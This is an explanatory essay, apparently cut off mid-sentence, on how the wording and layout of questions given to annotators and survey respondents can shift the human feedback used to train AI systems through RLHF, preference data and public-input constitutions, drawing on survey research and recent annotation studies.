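# How Question Wording Distorts the Human Feedback That Specifies AI Behaviour

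## How answers to questions become rules for an AI system

Human feedback consists of judgements that developers gather from people to decide how an AI system should behave. Developers pay people to say which of two chatbot replies is better, or to mark which comments count as hate speech. Occasionally they ask the public what rules an AI system should follow. In each case, one person writes a question, another answers it, and developers use the answer to train the system.

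Survey researchers have known for more than eighty years that answers depend partly on how a question is phrased. Changing a word or two can move a result by several percentage points, sometimes by much more. Such a shift is a *wording effect*. If the people who give feedback to AI developers react to phrasing as survey respondents do, then some of an AI system's behaviour reflects how questions were worded rather than what people want. Nobody can yet say how much. Few experiments have directly tested the wording of AI feedback, so much of the case rests on inference from surveys.

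### From the screen to the model

The best-known way that answers become rules for an AI system is through *preference data*, records of which outputs people preferred or how highly they rated them. An *annotator*, a person paid to judge outputs or other content, sees a prompt and several candidate replies. OpenAI's instructions for the annotators of InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, told them to "rank outputs from best to worst, including ties", in a passage reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The rankings therefore depended on what annotators took "best" to mean. Software then broke each ranking into pairs, six for four outputs and thirty-six for nine. The technical publisher O'Reilly estimates that the project's roughly 33,000 prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million of these comparisons.

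The comparisons train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any output a single number, meant to be higher the more people would like it. In the last step, the chatbot produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring outputs become more common. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The last step uses only the scoring rule fitted to people's answers, not the question they were asked.

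Much of what annotators express is lost in training. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic that offered eight steps between a strong preference for one reply and a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Training still reduced each answer to a binary signal of which reply the annotator preferred. Lambert adds that researchers have not thoroughly studied how subtle changes to the interface affect its users.

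Annotators may also classify outputs or other content instead of comparing them. For this they follow an *annotation guideline*, a set of written instructions on what to judge and by what standard. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators read a tutorial that defined hate speech and offensive language, with examples, and then mark whether each of up to 50 tweets contained either. They used the labels to train BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to make the same judgement about new tweets. A developer can use such a classifier to filter training text, or a chatbot's replies before they reach the user, so the annotators' interpretation of the definitions determines what is filtered out.

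Kern and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to five layouts of a task that used the same tweets. The share of annotations marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% in one layout to 33.5% in another. Classifiers trained on the five sets of labels also disagreed with one another about new tweets, though labels from any two groups of annotators would produce some disagreement. The experiment varied the layout and order of the questions but not their wording, so it is evidence that the form of a question can affect a trained model, but only indirect evidence that wording can.

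The remaining channel is the *public-input process*, a survey, vote or deliberation that asks non-specialists how an AI system should behave. Suppose organisers put the statement "An AI system should correct a user who says something false" to a few thousand people, who can agree, disagree or pass. The organisers keep the statements that win enough agreement and edit them into a *constitution*, a written list of principles for training or guiding a model. Training can then proceed much as in RLHF, except that a language model judges which of two outputs better fits a given principle. A phrase in a statement can therefore affect how people vote and, if the statement survives the editing, become part of the instruction to the judging model.

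Human answers are now one of several training signals. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace a shift since 2022 from RLHF alone towards rewards for results that a program can check, such as correct mathematical answers, and towards distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of several specialist models. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI judgements in the latest systems' preference data is unknown. AI feedback scales better than human annotation, but O'Reilly points out that it inherits the biases of the judging model.

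### Isolating the effect of a wording

Survey researchers measure the effect of wording with a *split-ballot experiment*. They write two versions of a questionnaire that are identical except for the wording of the question under study, and randomly assign each respondent to one of them. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in age, politics, patience and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference. Comparing answers from different years, or from different companies' annotators, can't isolate a wording effect because differences in the people or the dates could also explain a gap.

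The US polling organisation Pew does this often, according to its guide *Writing Survey Questions*. As an example of how wording affects answers, the guide cites a 2005 survey in which 51% of respondents favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting doctors assist such patients "in committing suicide".

The arithmetic is short, and the invented statement about false claims will serve to show it. Imagine that 500 people see the version with "correct" and another 500 see a version in which the AI system should "contradict" the user. Of the first group 62% agree, and of the second 54%. The estimated wording effect is the difference, 8 percentage points. Luck in who landed in which group would produce some gap even if the words made no difference, and the standard error measures the typical size of such a gap. For two proportions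 p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

which here comes to √(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.54 × 0.46/500), or about 0.031. That is 3.1 percentage points. Dividing 8 by 3.1 gives a z value of about 2.6, meaning that the observed gap is 2.6 standard errors wide. If the two words worked identically, a gap at least this wide would turn up in roughly one experiment in a hundred. A researcher would reasonably conclude that the wording matters, but the size of the effect remains vague: the usual 95% interval stretches from about 2 points to about 14.

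Even so, the wording could decide whether a statement is adopted. If the organisers had decided beforehand to keep every statement with at least 60% agreement, the "correct" form would enter the constitution and the "contradict" form would not. Organisers who had used only one form would not notice a problem.

The formula needs one adjustment for annotation because it treats every answer as independent. A survey respondent typically answers a given question once, but an annotator may label dozens of items in a row. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, each layout yielded about 9,000 annotations from fewer than 200 people. A person who is quick to see hate speech in one tweet will probably be quick to see it in the next, so 9,000 such labels carry less information than 9,000 answers from separate people. Kern and colleagues allowed for this clustering in their tests. An analyst who ignored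 it would get a standard error that is too small, and might well mistake differences between annotators for wording effects.

### What more answers can cure

People sometimes misread a reply, click the wrong button, or label tweets while half asleep. These slips go in both directions, so they largely cancel in an average over many answers. This is *random error*, and it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of answers. With 50,000 people per form in the invented experiment, a hundred times as many, the standard error would fall to a tenth of its size, about 0.3 points. The 8-point effect, if it is real, would stay at 8 points. An error like this, which pushes answers in a consistent direction, is *systematic*, and a developer who collects more answers to the same form gets a more precise figure that is still off by the same amount.

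*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a model of annotation. In its simpler version, an annotator's label equals the true label plus three errors. The first comes from the difficulty of the item, as in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar allows either the bird or the cage to be the talker. The second comes from the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as expertise or ideology, and the third from passing circumstances, such as fatigue. None of these errors represents wording, but one can add a fourth that is shared by everyone who answers the same form. Averaging over many annotators reduces the passing errors, and also the personal ones if annotators do not all lean the same way, but it does not reduce the wording error. If everyone answered the same form, the labels alone cannot separate the wording error from the true label,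 because the data contain only the sum of the two. Detecting the wording error requires a second form or a standard from outside the data.

Developers usually describe RLHF in a way that leaves no room for such a quantity. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states the common assumption that, for a given prompt, one reply has a fixed probability of winning against another, and disagreement among annotators is noise around that figure. On this view, the remedy for disagreement is more data. Some evidence already counts against treating all of it as noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This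 result shows that errors in preference data need not cancel, but it does not establish a wording effect, because it concerns inconsistent people rather than inconsistent questions.

### Wrong measures and different things

A split-ballot experiment can show that two forms of a question get different answers, but not whether either form is mistaken. Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’* describes a January 2019 experiment in which 60% of those asked about "jobs" said that plenty were available in their community, against 48% of those asked about "good jobs". This gap is not evidence of error, since good jobs are scarcer than jobs and each form may well have measured its own subject accurately. Adding "good" changed the question's *construct*, the term survey researchers use for what a question is meant to measure.

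The question about dying patients is harder to classify. Both versions describe much the same act, which suggests that at least one of the percentages misstates support for it. But someone who objects to suicide on principle could reply that the blunter version only states explicitly what the gentler one leaves vague. The invented pair is ambiguous in the same way. Contradicting someone sounds ruder than correcting them, so the 8-point difference may reflect opinions about manners.

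AI feedback raises this problem constantly, since "better", "more helpful" and "less harmful" have no agreed meaning against which to check an answer. According to Kern and colleagues, if a tweet has one true label, differences between layouts are noise in the annotations, but if the labels from different layouts are equally valid, the researcher's choice of layout changes the concept that the model learns. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, teach the distinction as two checks: whether a label is correct and whether it reflects the concept. A developer with a bad measure of helpfulness can look for a better question, but one with good measures of two kinds of helpfulness has to decide which kind the system should have, and experiments on wording can't settle that.

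### Is RLHF a survey?

Borrowing from survey research assumes that annotators and survey respondents do roughly the same task. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that they do in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*. An annotation screen looks much like a web survey, with a prompt and a fixed set of answers. Both annotators and respondents have to understand the question, search their memory, form a judgement and fit it to one of the options, and they can make mistakes or take shortcuts at any step. Both tasks also need accurate answers from a suitable range of people.

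Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that annotation tasks differ from surveys. A survey asks a limited number of different questions, mostly about the respondent, while an annotation task repeats nearly the same question about one outside object after another, often until the annotator chooses to stop. Pollsters want the percentage itself, while developers want patterns from which a model can predict labels for new material. A shift in answers that would ruin a poll might therefore matter less in training, or more, depending on where it falls. Annotation is most like a survey when developers ask for an opinion, such as which reply is most helpful, and survey research has found that answers to opinion questions are especially open to the influence of context. Eckman and colleagues suspected that plainer and less ambiguous prompts would yield better labels, but they knew of no research that had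 tested this.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) go further in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They argue that RLHF is best understood as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgements as a survey does, and determines what a system will and will not produce as moderation does. They find that it falls short of established survey standards on several counts, including whether the questions measure what developers want to measure and whether anyone has defined the population whose views are supposed to count. Their evidence is a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, which can show what the company has failed to disclose or justify, but not how much any particular question affected the answers.

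The comparison with content moderation limits the comparison with surveys. Pollsters want respondents' own views, whereas developers, as D'Alonzo and colleagues stress, tell annotators in advance how to interpret good behaviour. If a developer rewrites a guideline to get different labels, and gets them, the wording has worked as intended. The wording distorts the feedback when it changes the labels unintentionally, or when the developer presents the result as what people prefer. The lessons of survey research apply most directly where annotators or members of the public are supposed to give their own views. Developers then face a problem familiar to pollsters, which is that people do not always have a settled opinion before they are asked.

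## What people do when asked about something they have not settled

People asked for their date of birth recall it and report it, however the question is phrased. But someone asked whether a chatbot was right to steer a conversation away from slavery probably has no stored answer, so they have to work one out on the spot, partly from the question itself.

### Four steps to an answer

The psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering into four steps: understanding, recall, judgement and reporting. Wording can affect the answer at each step. The order is not strict. Eckman and colleagues note that reading the options can change what a person takes the question to mean, or bring something new to mind.

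People can understand the same word in a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Defining the word may not fix this, because survey respondents tend to skip instructions and leave definitions unopened, especially when they think they already know the term.

At the recall stage, the words of a question influence what comes to mind. During the Korean and Vietnam wars, Americans were more supportive of US involvement when pollsters mentioned communism in the question. The political scientist John Mueller, cited in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992), took this to mean that people's anti-communism was real but that they had to be reminded of it.

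When people form a judgement, they decide how much each consideration counts, and a phrase in the question can largely decide this for them. An annotator asked which of two replies is better "for a beginner" will probably put clarity ahead of completeness. The answer options can also distort how people report a judgement they have formed. Someone who finds two replies equally good has to report a preference they do not have if the screen has no option for a tie.

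### Shortcuts and missing opinions

Going through all four steps properly takes effort, so many people don't. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed that respondents often settle for a satisfactory answer when finding the best one demands too much thought or motivation. In 1991 Krosnick, a psychologist, developed the idea into a theory with two degrees of *satisficing*. In the weak form, people take all four steps carelessly and choose the first option that seems acceptable. In the strong form, they skip recall and judgement and look for an answer that will seem reasonable, for instance by agreeing with whatever the statement says or giving every item the same rating.

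Eye-tracking studies cited by Eckman and colleagues support part of this. They found that respondents do not read every option when told to select all that apply, and that shortcuts become more common as a survey gets longer. Annotation seems likely to encourage such shortcuts because it involves long runs of near-identical items. People who search their memory only briefly will also rely more on ideas supplied by the question, so satisficing probably makes some wording effects larger.

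Satisficers may have an opinion that they do not bother to consult, but other people have none. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse drew attention to how often people change their answers when pollsters ask them the same thing again. Zaller and Feldman give a typical case from 1980, in which interviewers asked the same Americans twice, six months apart, about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Converse argued that many people hold no meaningful belief on such matters and politely choose among the options almost at random. Researchers call the result a *non-attitude*.

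Around 1980 another political scientist, George Bishop, asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to a University of Cincinnati notice headed *Vanity Fair* (2019), and Bishop called their answers "pseudo-opinions". These answers were not necessarily random. Someone who distrusts the government might guess that an unfamiliar law deserves repeal. That answer would reflect something of the person's outlook rather than a view of the law itself, and it might have been different if Bishop had given the law another name.

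Christopher Achen and other critics of Converse argued that people do have stable attitudes, and that their answers fluctuate because survey questions are too vague to capture those attitudes precisely. On this account, the fluctuation is measurement error, which statisticians can correct for. Zaller and Feldman objected that this "error" makes up half or more of the variance in answers to typical attitude questions, and that nobody had explained what produced it.

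### Answers drawn from mixed considerations

Their explanation rests on three assumptions. First, most people have reasons, or "considerations", for favouring each side of most issues. Second, they answer a question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. Third, which considerations are salient is partly a matter of chance, but ideas a person has thought about recently, including those in the question itself, are more likely to come to mind.

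A calculation shows how this makes answers both unstable and sensitive to wording. Suppose that 80% of a person's considerations favour a proposal. If they answer from one consideration drawn at random, they will favour the proposal 80% of the time, and their answers in two interviews will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If they average five draws, they will favour it about 94% of the time, and their answers will match about 89% of the time. Now suppose a phrase in the question makes opposing considerations easier to recall, reducing the chance of drawing a favourable one from 80% to 70%. Among a thousand people who each answer from one consideration, about a hundred fewer will favour the proposal, though nobody's mix of considerations has changed. A person whose considerations all point one way will give the same answer under either wording.

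To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey of 457 Americans about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Interviewers spoke to them in May and to 360 of them again in June. Half of the respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the main ideas in the question before answering. Roughly three-quarters of those who discussed the ideas first showed some ambivalence on each issue. In May, one teacher wanted more public spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education.

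People with mixed considerations also tended to give less stable answers. In the group that explained itself afterwards, people whose remarks divided evenly between the two sides gave the same answer in both months 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the issue. People whose remarks all pointed one way did so 87% to 96% of the time. The evenly divided groups had only 7 to 11 people each, and the staff who classified the remarks disagreed on 10% to 15% of them. Conflict within a single interview hardly predicted a change of answer, which is a problem for anyone hoping to screen for ambivalence. Like the teacher, people were often unaware that they also held the other view.

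The theory also predicts whose answers should depend on how a survey is designed. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the country, but 73% were when interviewers had first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Tourangeau and colleagues later found that the influence of earlier questions was concentrated among people who called an issue very important but had mixed feelings about it. Their answers shifted by 19 percentage points on average, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending, while other people's did not shift. However, Zaller and Feldman themselves cite work showing that seemingly irrelevant features of a questionnaire affect all types of respondent, including those with firm opinions. Zaller also later acknowledged that the larger model he built on this theory overlooks some attitudes that are harder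 to shape.

Psychologists who study decisions reached a similar conclusion. Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever seems relevant, which is called a *constructed preference*. Part of the evidence is that people sometimes choose one option over another and then put a higher number on the one they rejected, and AI developers collect both kinds of answer.

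### Identical replies, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to AI feedback in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In their notation, an annotator's preference about an item can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means no preference. The recorded response depends on the item and on a condition, c, which covers the question's timing, wording and order. Developers normally collect a response under only one condition, and they cannot tell from a single response whether the annotator has a preference.

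They looked for evidence in two existing datasets. The larger, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it, and participants had no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

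Ghafouri and colleagues used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning to find 683 pairs of ratings in which the same annotator had rated replies to nearly identical prompts. In 136 pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. All but one of these 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, and in 44 of those both replies came from the same model. In the other 71, the annotator may simply have liked one reply more.

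Another figure has the same weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. The 56% probably comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs in their appendix, 55% of which differed by 15 points or more. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opened with up to four models answering the same prompt, which could produce as many as 48,000 pairs with identical prompts and different replies. Participants were asked to tell good replies from bad ones, so large score gaps within these pairs are normal. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), another analysis of PRISM, reports a median gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest scores in an opening turn.

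The 44 cases with the same prompt, reply and model are better evidence. Their scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four kinds of response, each with its own remedy.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Cases | Example, with one annotator's scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
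| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled from whatever stands out at the time | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a fault in the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet firm | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

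The categories are Ghafouri and colleagues' interpretation of the annotators' scores. They coded each case for its type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, the number of competing criteria and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it, then judged which category it belonged to. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based ones. They take this as a sign that the taxonomy captures real distinctions, but the result follows largely from their own reasoning, since they had decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores, and that they cannot say how common either is because they examined only inconsistent cases.

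People may also have given some of these scores at the same time, though Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as judgements made on different occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM participants saw two replies at a time from the same model, which could easily produce the same short greeting twice. They rated both and chose one, as *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes, and across the dataset chosen replies averaged 81.7 and the rest 54.1. Someone who has to pick between two identical greetings might score the pick higher just to register the choice. Some of the 44 gaps could have arisen this way, without any change of opinion over time.

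### Reworded prompts under an unchanged question

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence about wording in the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs, which supplied 673 pairs of ratings. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these (36%).

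They judged only three of the seven pairs to be equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected one prompt to seem more harmful. For example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12, and its pair asked the same about teenagers. About two-thirds of the 240 gaps come from these four pairs, where a gap may reflect careful reading. Only 31 ratings in these pairs clearly went against this expectation. One annotator, for instance, gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

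The three equivalent pairs produced 281 pairs of ratings. The two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of these, by 16 to 30 in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms" and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

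| Pair judged equivalent | Average scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the decisions are open to dispute. One of the two app prompts includes the words "without exploiting them", while the other includes "detailed steps". One Goldman Sachs prompt is about executives in general, and the other is about the chief executive. Two prompts that look alike may also differ in harm by design, because Li and colleagues generated their prompts as variants of seed prompts at graded levels of harm.

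Even if the pairs are equivalent, individual inconsistency is different from the wording effect that a split-ballot experiment measures. On the app prompts, more than a fifth of annotators gave the two versions scores over 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only about one point because people moved in both directions. Only the reactor pair shows a sizeable shift in the average. Nobody knows how much the scores would have differed if annotators had rated the same prompt twice, so the inconsistency may not all be due to wording.

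The study varied the wording of the prompts that people judged, but always asked the same question about them. This is the most important limitation for anyone interested in how developers phrase their questions. The result suggests that a dangerous request may get a different harm label when it is worded differently, which matters for training, but it does not show whether annotators would react similarly to a reworded instruction.

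A supplementary survey came closer to testing that. Fifteen participants rated two pairs of prompts adapted from PluriHarms. Average scores within a pair differed by 17.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant in one of the two pairs (p = 0.025). Two participants (about 13%) each gave ratings that differed by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because two people out of fifteen could not easily shift the averages that much. The survey also used two wordings of the question itself, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?", but Ghafouri and colleagues report no separate result for that change.

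### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The finding that inconsistency can reverse verdicts about harm uses another measure. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed for each annotator a and theme t

inconsistency = (variance of a's ratings within t) / (expected variance of equally many of a's ratings drawn at random)

A value near 1 means that an annotator's scores within a theme are as scattered as their scores in general. The measure does not compare repeated answers to the same question. An annotator who gives a mild question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 95 raises their "inconsistency" by distinguishing between them, and Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen prompts with different levels of harm.

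Annotators below the median on this measure rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. To test the effect on verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores over 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The headline figure of 18.6% of verdicts flipped by filtering matches only the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Filtering out the less consistent half by itself would flip 17, or about 11%.

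Some of those flips would probably have happened anyway. The dataset favours borderline prompts, where a small change in the panel can change the result of a vote, and the comparison has no control that removes a random half of the annotators. The 13-point gap is still good evidence that choosing annotators by this measure shifts the labels in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would improve a reward model.

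### Inattention and better noise models

Careless clicking would explain much of this more simply. An annotator who was barely looking could score the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, and PRISM participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the task. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that the inconsistencies vary with the framing and type of content. But they do not separately analyse the people who passed such checks, and the link with type of content depends partly on their own classification. Inattention therefore remains a serious possible explanation, particularly for the greeting scores. It explains the reactor pair less well, because careless clicks alone would be unlikely to lower one average by 15 points.

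Statisticians could object that they can already model noisy answers. The Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in reward modelling, converts the gap between two replies' scores into the probability that one beats the other, and researchers can add terms for each annotator's habits and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but argue that a single noise term would blur cases that need different treatment. Developers can learn something about values from a constructed preference if they keep track of how they asked, but they learn nothing about values from a non-attitude. Training on a weak preference can still be defensible, for example when an annotator prefers reply A in 75% of contexts. Statistical modelling can correct for wording effects only where developers have recorded more than one wording, since a model could then estimate a term for each.

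They also concede that it is still unknown how common these problems are in the data companies train on, and how much they alter the resulting models.

### When a preference should hold steady

Many judgements about AI outputs should stay the same when the question is reworded. If one reply says to boil an egg for eight minutes and another says three hours, almost any sensible question will get the same verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable answers when annotators understand what they are judging in the same way, already have a view, and can express it through the interface without distortion. They think comparisons with a clear difference in quality often meet these conditions.

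Familiarity also makes answers steadier. Zaller and Feldman's theory implies this for what they call "doorstep" issues, those close enough to everyday life that most people have given them some thought, and they cite several studies that tend to support it. But familiarity alone is not enough. Greetings are familiar, yet if the PRISM cases are any guide, people asked to rate one on a hundred-point scale may give scattered scores because there is nothing in it to prefer.

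The remaining condition, a shared criterion, is the hardest to check. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important various qualities are in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings that varied widely. But people can agree that helpfulness matters and still disagree about what it is. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", each will pass every test of consistency.

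## The choice of words in the question

If annotators read "helpful" in different ways, a developer can try another word. But a near-synonym may change what the question measures, as adding "good" to "jobs" did in Pew's experiment, and such changes are often hard to detect.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, asks whether the country is spending too much money, too little, or about the right amount on various problems. In 1984 its researchers randomly assigned respondents to see different names for the same items. Smith (1987) reports in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* that 24.6% thought the country spent too little on "welfare", compared with 64.0% for "assistance to the poor" and 69.3% for "caring for the poor". A year later, 19.3% wanted more spent on welfare and 64.7% wanted more spent on assistance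 to the poor. More than 700 people answered each version that year, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, and the gap is about 20 times that. Across these and other polls going back to 1968, Smith found that support for helping the poor averaged 39 points higher than support for welfare.

Most wording effects in the survey were smaller. *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (Rasinski, 1989) analysed eleven issues that appeared in the 1984, 1985 and 1986 experiments. Five showed a significant wording effect every year. The table gives the share of respondents who answered "too little" in 1986.

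| Less popular wording | More popular wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| "Welfare": 23.1% | "Assistance to the poor": 62.8% | 39.7 |
| "Assistance to big cities": 17.7% | "Solving the problems of the big cities": 48.2% | 30.5 |
| "Law enforcement": 52.9% | "Halting the rising crime rate": 66.8% | 13.9 |
| "Assistance to Blacks": 27.8% | "Improving the condition of Blacks": 36.5% | 8.7 |
| "Drug rehabilitation": 56.3% | "Dealing with drug addiction": 60.7% | 4.4 |

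On the other six issues, including defence, foreign aid and education, no effect appeared in all three years. This would have been hard to predict from the words alone. "Improving" raised support for spending on Black Americans, but it made no consistent difference to support for spending on schools.

One reason Smith considered for the unpopularity of "welfare" was that Americans hear it as a code word for race. But support for spending correlated about equally with racial attitudes under both wordings, which counts against race as the cause of the gap. Race could still be the cause, because if the word's racial association lowered everyone's support by the same amount, those correlations would not change.

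Smith preferred the other explanation, that the word "welfare" also makes people think of waste and bureaucracy. In 1984, people who opposed more welfare spending were more likely to call their own taxes too high, while opponents of more assistance to the poor were slightly less likely to say so. This evidence is thin, because the survey had no question about government waste and the link between welfare and taxes disappeared in 1985, which Smith treated as an outlier.

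Researchers had often assumed that wording affects answers by persuading people who lack firm opinions. If so, it should mainly affect political moderates and people with little education. Rasinski found only inconsistent support for this. In 1984, 17.9% of college-educated respondents thought the country spent too little on "assistance to big cities", but 51.0% thought it spent too little on "solving the problems of the big cities". Among people who had not finished high school, the rise was smaller, from 30.0% to 49.3%. Rasinski concluded that even minor changes of wording can alter what a question means to people, while acknowledging that the evidence was indirect. If the same holds for annotation, hiring better-educated annotators will not remove the effect of wording.

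The welfare gap shows the effect of wording alone only if people take both phrases to mean the same programmes, a condition that *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* calls programmatic equivalence. This condition may not hold, since someone might count a homeless shelter as assistance to the poor but not as welfare. Smith also found that food stamps, a specific programme for people on low incomes, were no more popular than welfare, so many Americans may want to help the poor while disliking the programmes that do it. Such people could answer the two questions differently without being inconsistent.

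### Two descriptions of the same outcome

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tried to hold the facts constant in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain option.

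Another 155 students read that under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. Yet both versions offer the same choice, since 400 of the 600 die if 200 survive, and the gamble is identical. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the answers differed because people avoid risk when they think of outcomes as gains and accept it when they think of them as losses.

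Critics can reply that the two versions may mean different things to readers, even when the experimenters have carefully matched the numbers. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200.

To compare two wordings of a question, it helps to ask whether a consistent person who understood both could have a good reason to answer them differently. In the disease problem, read as intended, there is no such reason, so the 50-point gap shows that the answers to at least one version misrepresent what people want. There are several good reasons to answer differently about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". Annotation tasks can contain both kinds of pair. Telling annotators that a reply gets nine out of ten facts right is equivalent to telling them that it gets one in ten wrong, but asking which reply is "clearer" instead of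 which is "better" changes the question. Some pairs that look like plain opposites, such as "forbid" and "allow", are harder to classify.

Question writers can also deliberately frame an issue by mentioning a consideration that bears on it. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) reports that changing such frames in a 1989 pilot survey altered the pattern of support in two of four issue areas. Zaller also expected framed questions to get steadier answers than the same questions without frames, but found only modest evidence for this. A developer who adds context to a question to get more consistent labels may change the labels without making them much more consistent.

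### Three questions about the same drive

A few researchers have changed the question asked in AI feedback itself. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) did so with a simple driving game. A van crosses a grid towards a destination worth 50 points. Each move loses one point, or two on brick. A coin adds a point, a roadblock takes one away, and hitting a sheep ends the trip and loses 50. Participants learned the scoring by driving the van themselves, then chose between two short paths at a time, most of them three moves long.

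There are two sensible ways to judge an unfinished trip. *Partial return* is the sum of the points earned along the path. *Regret* is the amount by which the path has lowered the best final score the van could have reached. When every move has a predictable result,

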